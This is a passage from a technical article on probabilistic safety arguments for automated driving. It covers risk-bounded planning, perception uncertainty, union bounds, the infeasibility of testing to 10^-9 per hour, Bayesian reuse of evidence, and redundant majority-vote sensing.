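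They tested the planner in 100 simulated entries onto a busy motorway and 100 simulated left turns across two occupied lanes. On the motorway, the observed share of time in violation closely followed the specified $\beta$ up to about 0.8. In the left turn, the car spent less time in violation than $\beta$ allowed when $\beta$ was low, because it did not enter the junction. For the three baseline planners, the observed risk had no interpretable relation to the specified risk.

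The most informative result is that collisions depended on how the planner modelled other drivers. The simulated drivers varied in five characteristics, such as preferred speed and following time, but the planner's 16 hypotheses varied only in following time. With these hypotheses, collisions appeared at $\beta \ge 0.6$. When Bernhard and Knoll gave the planner the drivers' true behaviour, there were none at any $\beta$. A larger allowance $\beta$ made the car rely more on its predictions and less on the envelope, so errors in the predictions mattered more. The simulated drivers all followed versions of a standard traffic model, and real drivers may differ from the planner's hypotheses in ways that no version of that model does.

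### From violations to collisions

A limit on violations is most useful if it also says something about collisions. Bernhard and colleagues end their 2022 paper with an outline of a formal safety argument, and Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a related one for slow, dense traffic, where collisions are less severe. The argument multiplies the violation risk by the probability that a violation leads to a collision during a given manoeuvre:

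$$P_{\text{col}} = \beta \cdot P_{\text{violate}\rightarrow\text{col}}.$$

For a lane change with $\beta = 0.1$ and an assumed second factor of $10^{-3}$, the collision probability is $10^{-4}$. The calculation applies only when the other vehicles stay within their own envelopes. Nobody has yet measured the second factor. Bernhard proposes estimating it from recorded traffic and simulations for each type of manoeuvre, across different speeds, traffic densities and envelope settings, and then standardising the values.

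The multiplication also has a problem with units. In Bernhard's planner, $\beta$ is a share of time, but the formula requires the probability that a lane change includes a violation. If one lane change in ten were in violation from start to finish, the two would be equal and the stated figure would be right. If every lane change were in violation for a tenth of its duration, the probability of a violation would be 1 and the collision probability would be $10^{-3}$, ten times the stated figure. The expected share of time can never exceed the probability of at least one violation, so if the second factor is a probability per violation, the formula can only err by understating the collision probability. An argument of this kind would need either a count of violations or a collision rate per second in violation.

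Uncertainty about perception and uncertainty about other drivers' behaviour still need to be combined. For future work, Bernhard suggests restricting the planner to actions that respect the probabilistic envelope for perception errors, and then combining the two risks. The dissertation's own experiments assume accurate sensing.

### Actions that are safe in every credible scene

A wider following distance does not help when an object's class is uncertain. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues developed a more general method called PURSS, or Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki explains that the perception software outputs a set of credible scenes instead of one, with a stated confidence that the set contains the true scene. For example, it gives a speed as an interval and assigns an object that might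 be a pedestrian or a cyclist to a broader class that includes both.

The car may then take only actions that RSS allows in every scene in the set. If $S$ is the set, $s^*$ is the true scene and $\text{Safe}(s)$ contains the actions that RSS allows in scene $s$, the car chooses an action $a$ from

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Safe}(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(a \in \text{Safe}(s^*)) \ge P(s^* \in S).$$

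The inequality holds because, if the set contains the true scene, an action that is safe in every scene in the set is also safe in the true scene. Hoss and colleagues describe the perception system's confidence as a lower bound on the probability of a guaranteed safe action. The bound can be pessimistic because an action may be safe even if the true scene is outside the set.

PURSS also treats a perception error as a potential safety risk only if the perceived scene allows an action that the true scene does not. For example, mistaking a pedestrian who is walking very slowly for one who is standing still doesn't matter if RSS allows the same actions in both cases. Hoss and colleagues describe a later extension that measures how bad an error could be. It compares the worst outcome of the actions the car would choose from its own perception with the worst outcome under a reference system. The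 published case study covers errors in classifying road users and leaves missed objects and wrong positions to future work.

In Czarnecki's example, the perception software must at all times detect whether something is blocking the lane and give its distance to within 5 cm, with an error probability of $10^{-9}$. 90% of the time, it must also distinguish a vehicle ahead from a static obstruction, with a distance accurate to 25 cm, a speed accurate to 0.5 m/s and an error probability of $10^{-4}$. When it can't make this distinction, the car has to choose an action that suits both a vehicle and a static obstruction. The example gives no unit of exposure for these probabilities. If $10^{-9}$ applied to each decision, the union bound for an hour at 10 decisions per second would be $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

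In principle, PURSS can handle misses, because the set can include scenes with objects that the detector did not report. But if the detector overlooks one car in 10,000 and the required confidence allows one error in a billion, the set will often have to include an undetected car. This brings back the problem of a vehicle having to plan for an invisible obstacle everywhere. Ruling out such scenes would require a second, more reliable source of information.

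The main assumption is that the perception software achieves the stated confidence. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that developers could not assure machine learning to the level of certainty that collision avoidance requires, and that methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs were still far from practical. PURSS therefore specifies what the perception software must achieve and leaves its developers to find evidence that it does.

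### Bounding the risk of a whole path

The methods so far mostly concern a single moment. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* bounds the collision probability for a whole path through obstacles whose positions and shapes are uncertain. It surrounds each estimated obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the entire true obstacle with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_i$. If the path stays out of every shadow, the robot can hit an obstacle only if that obstacle extends outside its shadow, so

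$$P(\text{collision}) \le \sum_i \epsilon_i.$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the path. A robot can pass the same obstacle a thousand times without adding to the risk, because the obstacle is either inside its shadow or not. A method that added up separate probabilities for each moment would count the same possible error a thousand times.

The algorithm expands each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the path, and takes the corresponding probability as that obstacle's share of the risk. Distant obstacles therefore get large shadows and small shares, whereas equal shares would give a distant obstacle as much of the total risk as one beside the path. In one test, separate shares certified a path that equal shares failed to certify, with a collision probability of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The algorithm needed only six geometric checks per obstacle. Its running time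 grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, whereas the time for simulation by random sampling grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, because rarer failures take more samples to observe.

This efficiency comes from assuming the shape of the distribution. The paper treats obstacles as solids with flat faces and assumes that the parameters of each face have a Gaussian distribution. Its method can calculate a probability of $10^{-5}$ without any observed failures only because the Gaussian formula supplies the tail. An undetected obstacle has no shadow, and the bound assumes that obstacles do not move.

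A robot that replans can keep every plan below the limit and still exceed it over the whole run, as in the earlier example. In the paper's solution, the risk already taken plus the risk of the remaining plan must stay below the limit at every moment. The risk from the first obstacle still counts after the robot has survived it. The limit must also hold for every sequence of observations. Otherwise a robot could choose by coin toss between a path with a risk of $1.5\epsilon$ and one with a risk of $0.5\epsilon$, and meet the limit of $\epsilon$ only on average.

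*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar replacement in a system that decides when a car should consult a large AI model in the cloud. The original requirement is that the car's whole path avoid a given object with at least a chosen probability. Checking this in real time would be too slow, so the system enlarges the object and requires the path to avoid the enlarged version. The margin added on every side is just large enough that, with the chosen probability, neither of the two horizontal position errors exceeds it. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the chosen probability is 0.99, the margin is 1.4 m.

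This replacement is sound for a single object whose position error does not change along the path. But the probability applies to each object separately. With 20 objects at 0.99 each, the bound on the total collision risk is 0.2, so a designer with a limit for the whole scene must divide it among the objects. The enlargement also leaves out errors in the object's size, even though the detector estimates those too. Above all, Chen and colleagues assume the detector's estimate of its own error is correct. A neural network learns to output the variance along with the position, and if it is overconfident about an unusual object, the enlarged object will be too small.

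### From one decision to one hour

Let $V_t$ be a violation at decision $t$, with a probability of at most $p$. Over the 36,000 decisions that a car makes in an hour, the union bound gives

$$P(\text{at least one violation in an hour}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{36{,}000} P(V_t) \le 36{,}000\,p.$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$, the bound is 36, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The same bound gives the earlier limit of about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per decision for a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

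The union bound holds no matter how the errors are related, which is why it can be loose. The actual hourly probability depends on whether violations come one at a time or in long episodes. In the table, the probability per decision is always $10^{-3}$.

| How the violations occur | Average episodes per hour | Probability of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each decision | 36 | almost 1 |
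| In episodes of 5 seconds | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Throughout one hour in every 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Assuming independence would overstate the hourly probability by a factor of nearly 1,000 in the last case, which could arise if someone knocks a camera out of alignment before one drive in a thousand. That case is not necessarily the safest, because the total time in violation is the same and a car that spends a whole hour too close is much more likely to be too close when the car in front brakes hard.

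Assuming independence can also make the system look much safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in one decision out of 10,000, and a collision requires 20 misses in a row, which takes two seconds. If the misses were independent, the probability of 20 in a row would be $10^{-80}$. Now suppose that one miss in 100 has a lasting cause, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, and belongs to a run of misses lasting at least two seconds. About one decision in a million then falls in such a run, so the independence assumption understates the probability by a factor of around $10^{74}$.

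Assuming that decisions are independent does not ease the requirement, because the exact formula, $1 - (1-p)^n$, is almost equal to $np$ when $np$ is small. The limit per decision is still $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$. Evidence that violations cluster would ease it. If every violation came in a five-second episode of 50 decisions, the permitted probability per decision would rise to about $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$, while the hourly limit would remain one episode in a billion hours.

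Measuring how often episodes begin and how long they last is therefore more useful than counting bad decisions. This requires data that keeps successive errors in order, which a test set of shuffled images does not. Czarnecki likewise argues that developers must consider uncertainty over time and for the complete perception system, because some facts about a scene take longer to become certain than others.

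### Guarantees over a fixed horizon

Some controllers bound the probability of leaving the safe set over a whole manoeuvre or a fixed number of steps. Many use a control barrier function, a function of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At each step, the controller allows only actions that keep the function's value at or above a certain level.

*Safety Under Uncertainty* (2023) tests a version with specified risk limits on a simulated motorway merge among ten other vehicles. With the risk limited to 0.01, the car merged safely in all 1,000 trials, always behind the same vehicle. With a limit of 0.12, it drove more boldly, going ahead of that vehicle in about a quarter of its 914 safe merges. The failure rate of 8.6% was within the limit. These risks are per merge, so an hourly figure would also depend on how often the car merges.

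*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* removes the need to know how the uncertain quantity, the acceleration of the car ahead, is distributed. The method collects 10,000 samples of this acceleration and uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into an error bound, to find a braking rate that the car ahead will rarely exceed. The controller then limits the following car's acceleration in case the car ahead brakes that hard. In this example, the safe set requires a gap of 20 m plus 0.5 m for each 1 m/s at which the cars are closing.

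The example permits a failure probability of 0.2 over ten steps. If the chance of a failure at each step is $\delta$ and the steps are independent, the car stays safe throughout with probability $(1-\delta)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives $\delta \approx 0.022$. The method then raises its braking estimate, because a set of 10,000 samples may contain too few hard stops. With this correction, the average assumed braking rate was 2.1 m/s², compared with 1.56 m/s² without it and 8 m/s² in the worst case.

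With the correction, the controller met its safety criterion in 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials, each with new samples, against a required 85%. Without it, the controller did so in only 52%. The uncorrected estimate gives the right coverage on average over many sets of samples, but a car that keeps using one set may get lower coverage from it. The corrected version also allowed 5.9 m/s² more acceleration on average than planning for the worst case.

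These figures are far too weak to support an hourly safety claim. Each step lasts 0.01 s, so the guarantee permits a failure probability of 0.2 over a tenth of a second. Extending it to an hour with a limit of $10^{-9}$ would require a $\delta$ of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$, which would take roughly $10^{30}$ samples with the paper's correction. A tighter correction would require fewer samples, but still more than a fleet could collect.

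The method doesn't need a known distribution, but it does need independent samples from the distribution the car will meet on the road. Accelerations 0.01 s apart are far from independent, since a driver who is braking hard will almost certainly still be braking hard a hundredth of a second later. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not directly cover such dependence or a change in the distribution. The method also assumes exact knowledge of the gap and both speeds, so in its present form it bounds the risk from the other driver but not from perception.

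*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) does include perception. Its controller samples many possible ways of steering and uses the outcomes to bound the probability of a collision over a finite horizon, at a stated confidence level. In a demonstration, the controller steered a small fixed-wing aircraft around obstacles using an onboard depth camera.

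To predict a collision, the controller has to predict what the camera will see from places the aircraft has not reached yet. A neural network trained earlier generates these readings. More samples tighten the bound that holds under its predictions, but they don't correct the network if it leaves out a thin wire or a bare branch.

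## How much testing a very small probability requires

The methods above turn an error distribution, or a set of samples, into a bound on violations. Someone must still show that the distribution is correct, and for the smallest probabilities this takes more testing than anyone can do.

### A test without failures

Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that failures in different hours are independent. It then gets through $n$ hours without a failure with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. If testers run it for $n$ hours and see no failure, they can reject every rate at which such a clean run would have had a probability below 0.05. The remaining rates satisfy

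$$e^{-\lambda n} \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \le \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% upper limit. To support a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the system must run for $3 \times 10^9$ hours without failing, which would take a single car about 340,000 years. Higher confidence requires more hours without failure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same formula, with a factor of 9.2 instead of 3 for 99.99% confidence. For 99.9% confidence the factor is 6.9, and dividing it by 2,036 collision-free miles gives the earlier motorway limit of 0.0034 failures per mile.

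Testing can support modest limits. The example claim in the first section, a violation in at most one hour in 10,000, requires about 30,000 hours without a violation, or 300 hours from each of 100 cars. But a car that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail this test. A car whose true rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of passing, and a car needs to be about 28 times better than the limit to have a 90% chance. Allowing one violation makes the test easier for a car that is better than the limit, but the required hours rise to 4.7 divided by the limit, over 50% more.

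The limit is also an average over the test conditions. If a tenth of the hours were in rain, the limit for rain alone is $30/n$. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, draws on Bayesian assessments that let the failure rate vary with the environment.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask how easily a dangerous system could pass unnoticed. If an accident has probability $p < 0.1$ in each sample, and testers take $1/p$ independent samples, then

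$$P(\text{no accident}) = (1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

For small $p$ the true value is close to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Suppose the target is $10^{-9}$ accidents per hour and a car has ten times that rate. The car has a better than one in three chance of driving $10^8$ hours without an accident, which would give it the same record as a car that never crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that checking a rate of $10^{-9}$ takes more than $10^9$ hours, or the equivalent of recording 3.3 million cars for a year. A 95% confidence limit would take three times as many hours.

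### Larger fleets

The best-known estimate for road vehicles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They compared autonomous cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ formula, showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires nearly 100 fatalities, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

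In December 2025, a contributor to a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the arithmetic but asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet would shorten the test, and a million cars would need less than two years, but the manufacturer would have to put the cars on the road before knowing whether they were safe enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a cyclic dependency, in which the uncertainty is too large to justify deployment but only large-scale deployment can settle it. The paper proposes basing the first decision on an expectation of safety, supported by validation and sound engineering, and continuing to check that expectation after deployment.

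A target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour is not excessively strict, because large fleets accumulate so many hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A hundred million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would average 30 failures a year.

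### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

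Software developers hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second, because it would so rarely cause a failure. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures all depend on the trend continuing across some twelve orders of magnitude, which nobody could check.

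Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Developers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are rare. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

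A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that a repair has not made the software worse is to run the repaired version for a long time without failure.

### Why planning and sensing differ

This is especially a problem for cars, whose software changes often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts testing as evidence for a reliability claim only if it was done on the same software version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that any change to the planning software means testing must start over, because other road users react to the car and a changed planner therefore leads it into different situations.

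They are less concerned about sensing, because engineers can replay old recordings through new perception software instead of driving again after each update. They say that although the recordings come from human drivers, any reasonable driving policy would have only a minor effect on the distribution of scenes. They acknowledge in a footnote that the car's actions might change its view of the environment, but expect to correct for this by altering the recordings to imitate other views (data augmentation).

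An image from last year is still a valid input for this year's detector, but a small change in the distribution of scenes can greatly change the failure rate. Following a lorry more closely hides more of the road ahead, and braking harder tips the camera further down. Suppose a detector fails once in every 1,000 hours spent close behind a tall lorry, and never anywhere else. If human drivers spend one hour in 100,000 there, the failure rate estimated from their recordings is $10^{-8}$ per hour. If the autonomous car spends one hour in 1,000 there, its rate is $10^{-6}$ per hour. A difference in driving that affects only about 0.1% of the time therefore changes the failure rate by a factor of 100. Augmenting the recordings would help if the engineers knew that lorries were the problem.

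Reusing recordings also weakens the evidence they provide. Once developers have studied the system's failures on a recording and corrected them, success on that recording is no longer independent evidence about the new version.

Replay also requires someone to establish what was in each scene. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling enough images to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. Their most favourable assumptions include one image for every ten metres driven, a tenfold improvement on human driving, and five minutes' work per image at the German minimum wage. Even so, they estimated that 1.5 trillion images would be needed, at a cost of €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would be much cheaper, but the labels would have to be wrong less often than the detector under test. Shalev-Shwartz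 and colleagues hope to need far less data by combining sensing systems that fail independently.

### Why a good fit can hide a bad tail

A designer might instead fit a distribution to a feasible amount of data and read the small probability off the curve. The 6.6 m margin in the earlier examples came from such a curve. However, the claim concerns the tail of the distribution, and the data that determine the fit lie almost entirely in the middle.

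As an illustration, suppose that a gap sensor's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m in 99.9% of measurements. In the other 0.1%, perhaps because of a reflection or a partly hidden car, the standard deviation is 5 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.01 m, and an engineer who fits a single Gaussian with this value gets the following probabilities:

| Gap overestimated by more than | True probability | Fitted Gaussian |
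|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 3 m | $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 4 m | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6 m | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The fit looks excellent up to 3 m but is wrong by a factor of about 75,000 at 6 m. On average, 10,000 measurements would include about one error above 6 m, which the engineer might well discard as an outlier. More data from ordinary conditions would make the fitted standard deviation more precise but would not correct the shape of the curve.

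Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found this problem in predictions of how other drivers will move, using the highD motorway recordings. Many planners surround each predicted path with a region that the other car should leave with probability at most $\delta$. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need $\delta$ below $10^{-8}$, but the smallest value they found in published work was 0.001. If $\delta$ applies to each ten-second plan, 0.001 allows the other car to leave the region about once every three hours. Even $10^{-8}$ allows $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ such violations per hour, which is 3,600 times the $10^{-9}$ target.

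The test was designed to be as easy as possible. For every test path, the training data contained similar situations in which the car's first two seconds of movement matched to within two feet, and the model was given the driver's intended lane. The fitted Gaussian was roughly right for $\delta$ of 0.01 or more. Below that it was highly inaccurate, and mixtures of two to four Gaussians were no better. The five-standard-deviation region, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of roughly $10^{-7}$, extended into the neighbouring lanes, so a planner that stayed out of it could hardly overtake.

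In a further test with artificial data, Cheng and colleagues fitted Gaussians to 10,000 points and checked them against 10 million more. The fit worked well when the data were Gaussian. When they added unevenly shaped noise, violations at low $\delta$ were about ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training data did not help.

Methods that assume no particular shape need more data than is available instead. Cheng and colleagues computed regions directly from the observed share of paths inside them, and found that the data required grew in proportion to $1/\delta$. Reaching $10^{-8}$ would take trillions of kilometres of driving, and all the cars and lorries in the United States drove about five trillion in 2018. The estimate for $10^{-8}$ is extrapolated far beyond the recordings, although a theoretical lower bound grows at the same rate. The experiments show that a good fit at 0.01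 is no evidence for a claim at $10^{-8}$, but they concern human drivers, so they don't show how badly a Gaussian would fit a particular sensor.

### Starting from prior confidence

All these calculations assume that nothing is known about the car except its test record. A contributor to the discussion on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Bayesian inference addresses this question by starting from a prior distribution, which describes what an assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. "95% confidence" then means that the assessor assigns the claim a probability of 0.95, which is different from the confidence level of a statistical procedure.

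The choice of prior matters a great deal when testing produces few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then takes the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to autonomous vehicles using two beliefs. The first is that the failure rate has probability $\theta$ of being no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. The second is that events like sudden tyre failure keep the rate from being lower than some floor, such as $10^{-15}$ per mile. Evidence for $\theta$ could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or verification of a simple safety subsystem that stops the car.

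After a test without failures, the least favourable prior puts the rate exactly at $\epsilon$ if the car met its goal and just above the claimed limit $p$ if it did not. For small rates, the distance needed to reach confidence $c$ is then

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human fatality rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence. Their paper reports the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

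| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. But to use the lower figure, an assessor must be 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The driving only raises confidence in a much weaker claim from 90% to 95%. Whether the lower figure is legitimate depends almost entirely on how the assessor arrived at the 90%, which can't be checked with the formula.

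The strictest targets remain untestable with this method. With a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour and 90% prior confidence in a rate of $10^{-10}$, the formula gives 830 million failure-free hours instead of three billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a limit below the engineering goal $\epsilon$, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect a lower rate.

A failure during the test greatly increases the mileage required. To support a limit of $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$ per mile after one fatality, conservative Bayesian inference with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable prior after a fatality, a car that met its goal would be as safe as the floor allows. Such a car would almost never have a fatality, so the one observed is strong evidence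 that the car missed its goal. Raising the floor from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-12}$ would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, a large effect for a number that is so hard to determine.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the argument that every software change resets the mileage count to zero. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because in this calculation the strong belief about the engineering goal applies only to the old version. A small update with good evidence can therefore rely on much of the old version's record, though 99% confidence is demanding given what Littlewood and Strigini found about repairs.

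Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar calculation to a car that keeps its software but moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and aim to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They base the 90% on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, but use judgement to get from those shares to that level of confidence.

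The amount of testing required can also depend on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned action. It can fail by missing a danger or by reacting to one that isn't there (a ghost). Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. After one failure, an assessor whose log doesn't record the type can regain 95% confidence with enough further failure-free operation. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who knows that the failure was a miss may never regain it, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor's failures would all be ghosts. The less detailed log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is designed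 to be conservative. The second assessor can regain confidence if they can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, which requires separate evidence about misses and ghosts.

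## Combining unreliable detectors into a reliable decision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also treat misses and ghosts (false detections) separately in their answer to the testing problem. They propose three sensing subsystems that use different technologies, each of which decides whether the current situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority, so its decision is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong at once. If each subsystem is rarely wrong and they fail independently, the majority decision is wrong far less often than the individual subsystems, and testers need to check only the subsystems.

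The reason for having three subsystems instead of two is that a majority of three can make both ghosts and misses rare. Weast considers a camera channel and a separate radar and lidar channel that each fail once in $10^4$ hours, and multiplies the two rates to get one joint failure in $10^8$ hours. This works for misses if the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger. But the car then brakes for every ghost from either channel, which would happen about once in 5,000 hours if each channel produced one in $10^4$ hours. Requiring both channels to agree would make ghosts rare but misses common. Weast treats ghosts as a matter of comfort, provided that the drivers behind keep a safe distance.

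### The bound on a majority vote

Suppose that in any hour each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$ and reports a ghost with probability at most $p$. Let $m_i$ be the event that subsystem $i$ misses a danger. For any two subsystems, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that

$$P(m_i \text{ and } m_j) \le c\,P(m_i)\,P(m_j) \le c\,p^2.$$

The constant $c$ limits how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. Independent subsystems satisfy the condition with $c = 1$. The condition sets no lower limit because it does no harm if two subsystems fail together less often than independent ones would.

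The majority misses a danger only if at least one of the three pairs does. Adding up the pairs gives a probability of at most $3cp^2$. The same reasoning gives at most $3cp^2$ for ghosts, so

$$P(\text{the majority misses a danger or reports a ghost}) \le 6\,c\,p^2.$$

For a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, $p$ can be as high as $\sqrt{10^{-9}/(6c)}$. The table lists the test hours needed to demonstrate this, using the earlier rule that establishing a 95% upper confidence limit of $p$ takes about $3/p$ hours without a failure.

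| $c$ | Permitted $p$ per hour | Failure-free hours for each subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 230,000 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 23 million |

Testing the whole system directly would take three billion hours. With $c = 1$, the argument reduces this by a factor of about 13,000, to about 230,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a figure on the order of $10^5$ examples. One car can record data for all three subsystems at once, so the hours do not triple, but being 95% sure of all three limits together raises the requirement to about 320,000 hours.

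The bound is generous in that it counts two misses in the same hour as a joint failure, even if they happen 40 minutes apart. If the misses were independent and lasted a second each, they would overlap in only about one such hour in 1,800. Setting $c = 1$ per hour therefore already allows subsystems to fail at the same moment far more often than independent subsystems would.

### What separate tests leave out

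Testing the subsystems separately gives an estimate of $p$ but not of $c$. For $c = 1$, the radar can miss a danger in at most one of every 77,000 hours in which the camera fails. If the radar instead misses every danger that the camera misses, $c$ is about 77,000 and the vote is no better than a single subsystem. The separate test results could be identical in both cases.

Testers could try to measure the joint failures directly. The argument divides the permitted error among six pairs of failures, so each pair may occur together with a probability of at most $10^{-9}/6$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. Demonstrating that a pair meets this limit takes about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ hours without a joint failure, which is six times as long as the test of the whole system that the argument was meant to replace.

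A small example shows how much of the result comes from the assumption. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They imagine 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in which three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses a pedestrian with probability

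$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops. If the second sensor's one failure had occurred in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, and a direct estimate would be 2/1002, about 180 times the earlier estimate. Even if no failures coincided, 1,000 encounters alone would support a 95% upper limit no lower than about 0.003. Werling and colleagues present independence as an assumption for a first analysis and model dependence explicitly later in the paper.

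### How much correlation the argument can bear

Gottschalk and colleagues express dependence as a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if two subsystems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When both have the same small failure probability $p$, the probability that they fail together is approximately

$$p^2 + \rho\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \approx 1 + \frac{\rho}{p}.$$

The first term shrinks with the square of $p$, but the second only in proportion to $p$. At the $p$ permitted in the table, a $c$ of 100 allows for very little dependence, because it corresponds to a correlation of just 0.00013. With a correlation of 0.01, $p$ would have to be below $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$, and each subsystem would need 180 million failure-free hours. Above a correlation of about 0.17, the separate tests would take longer than a direct test of the whole system.

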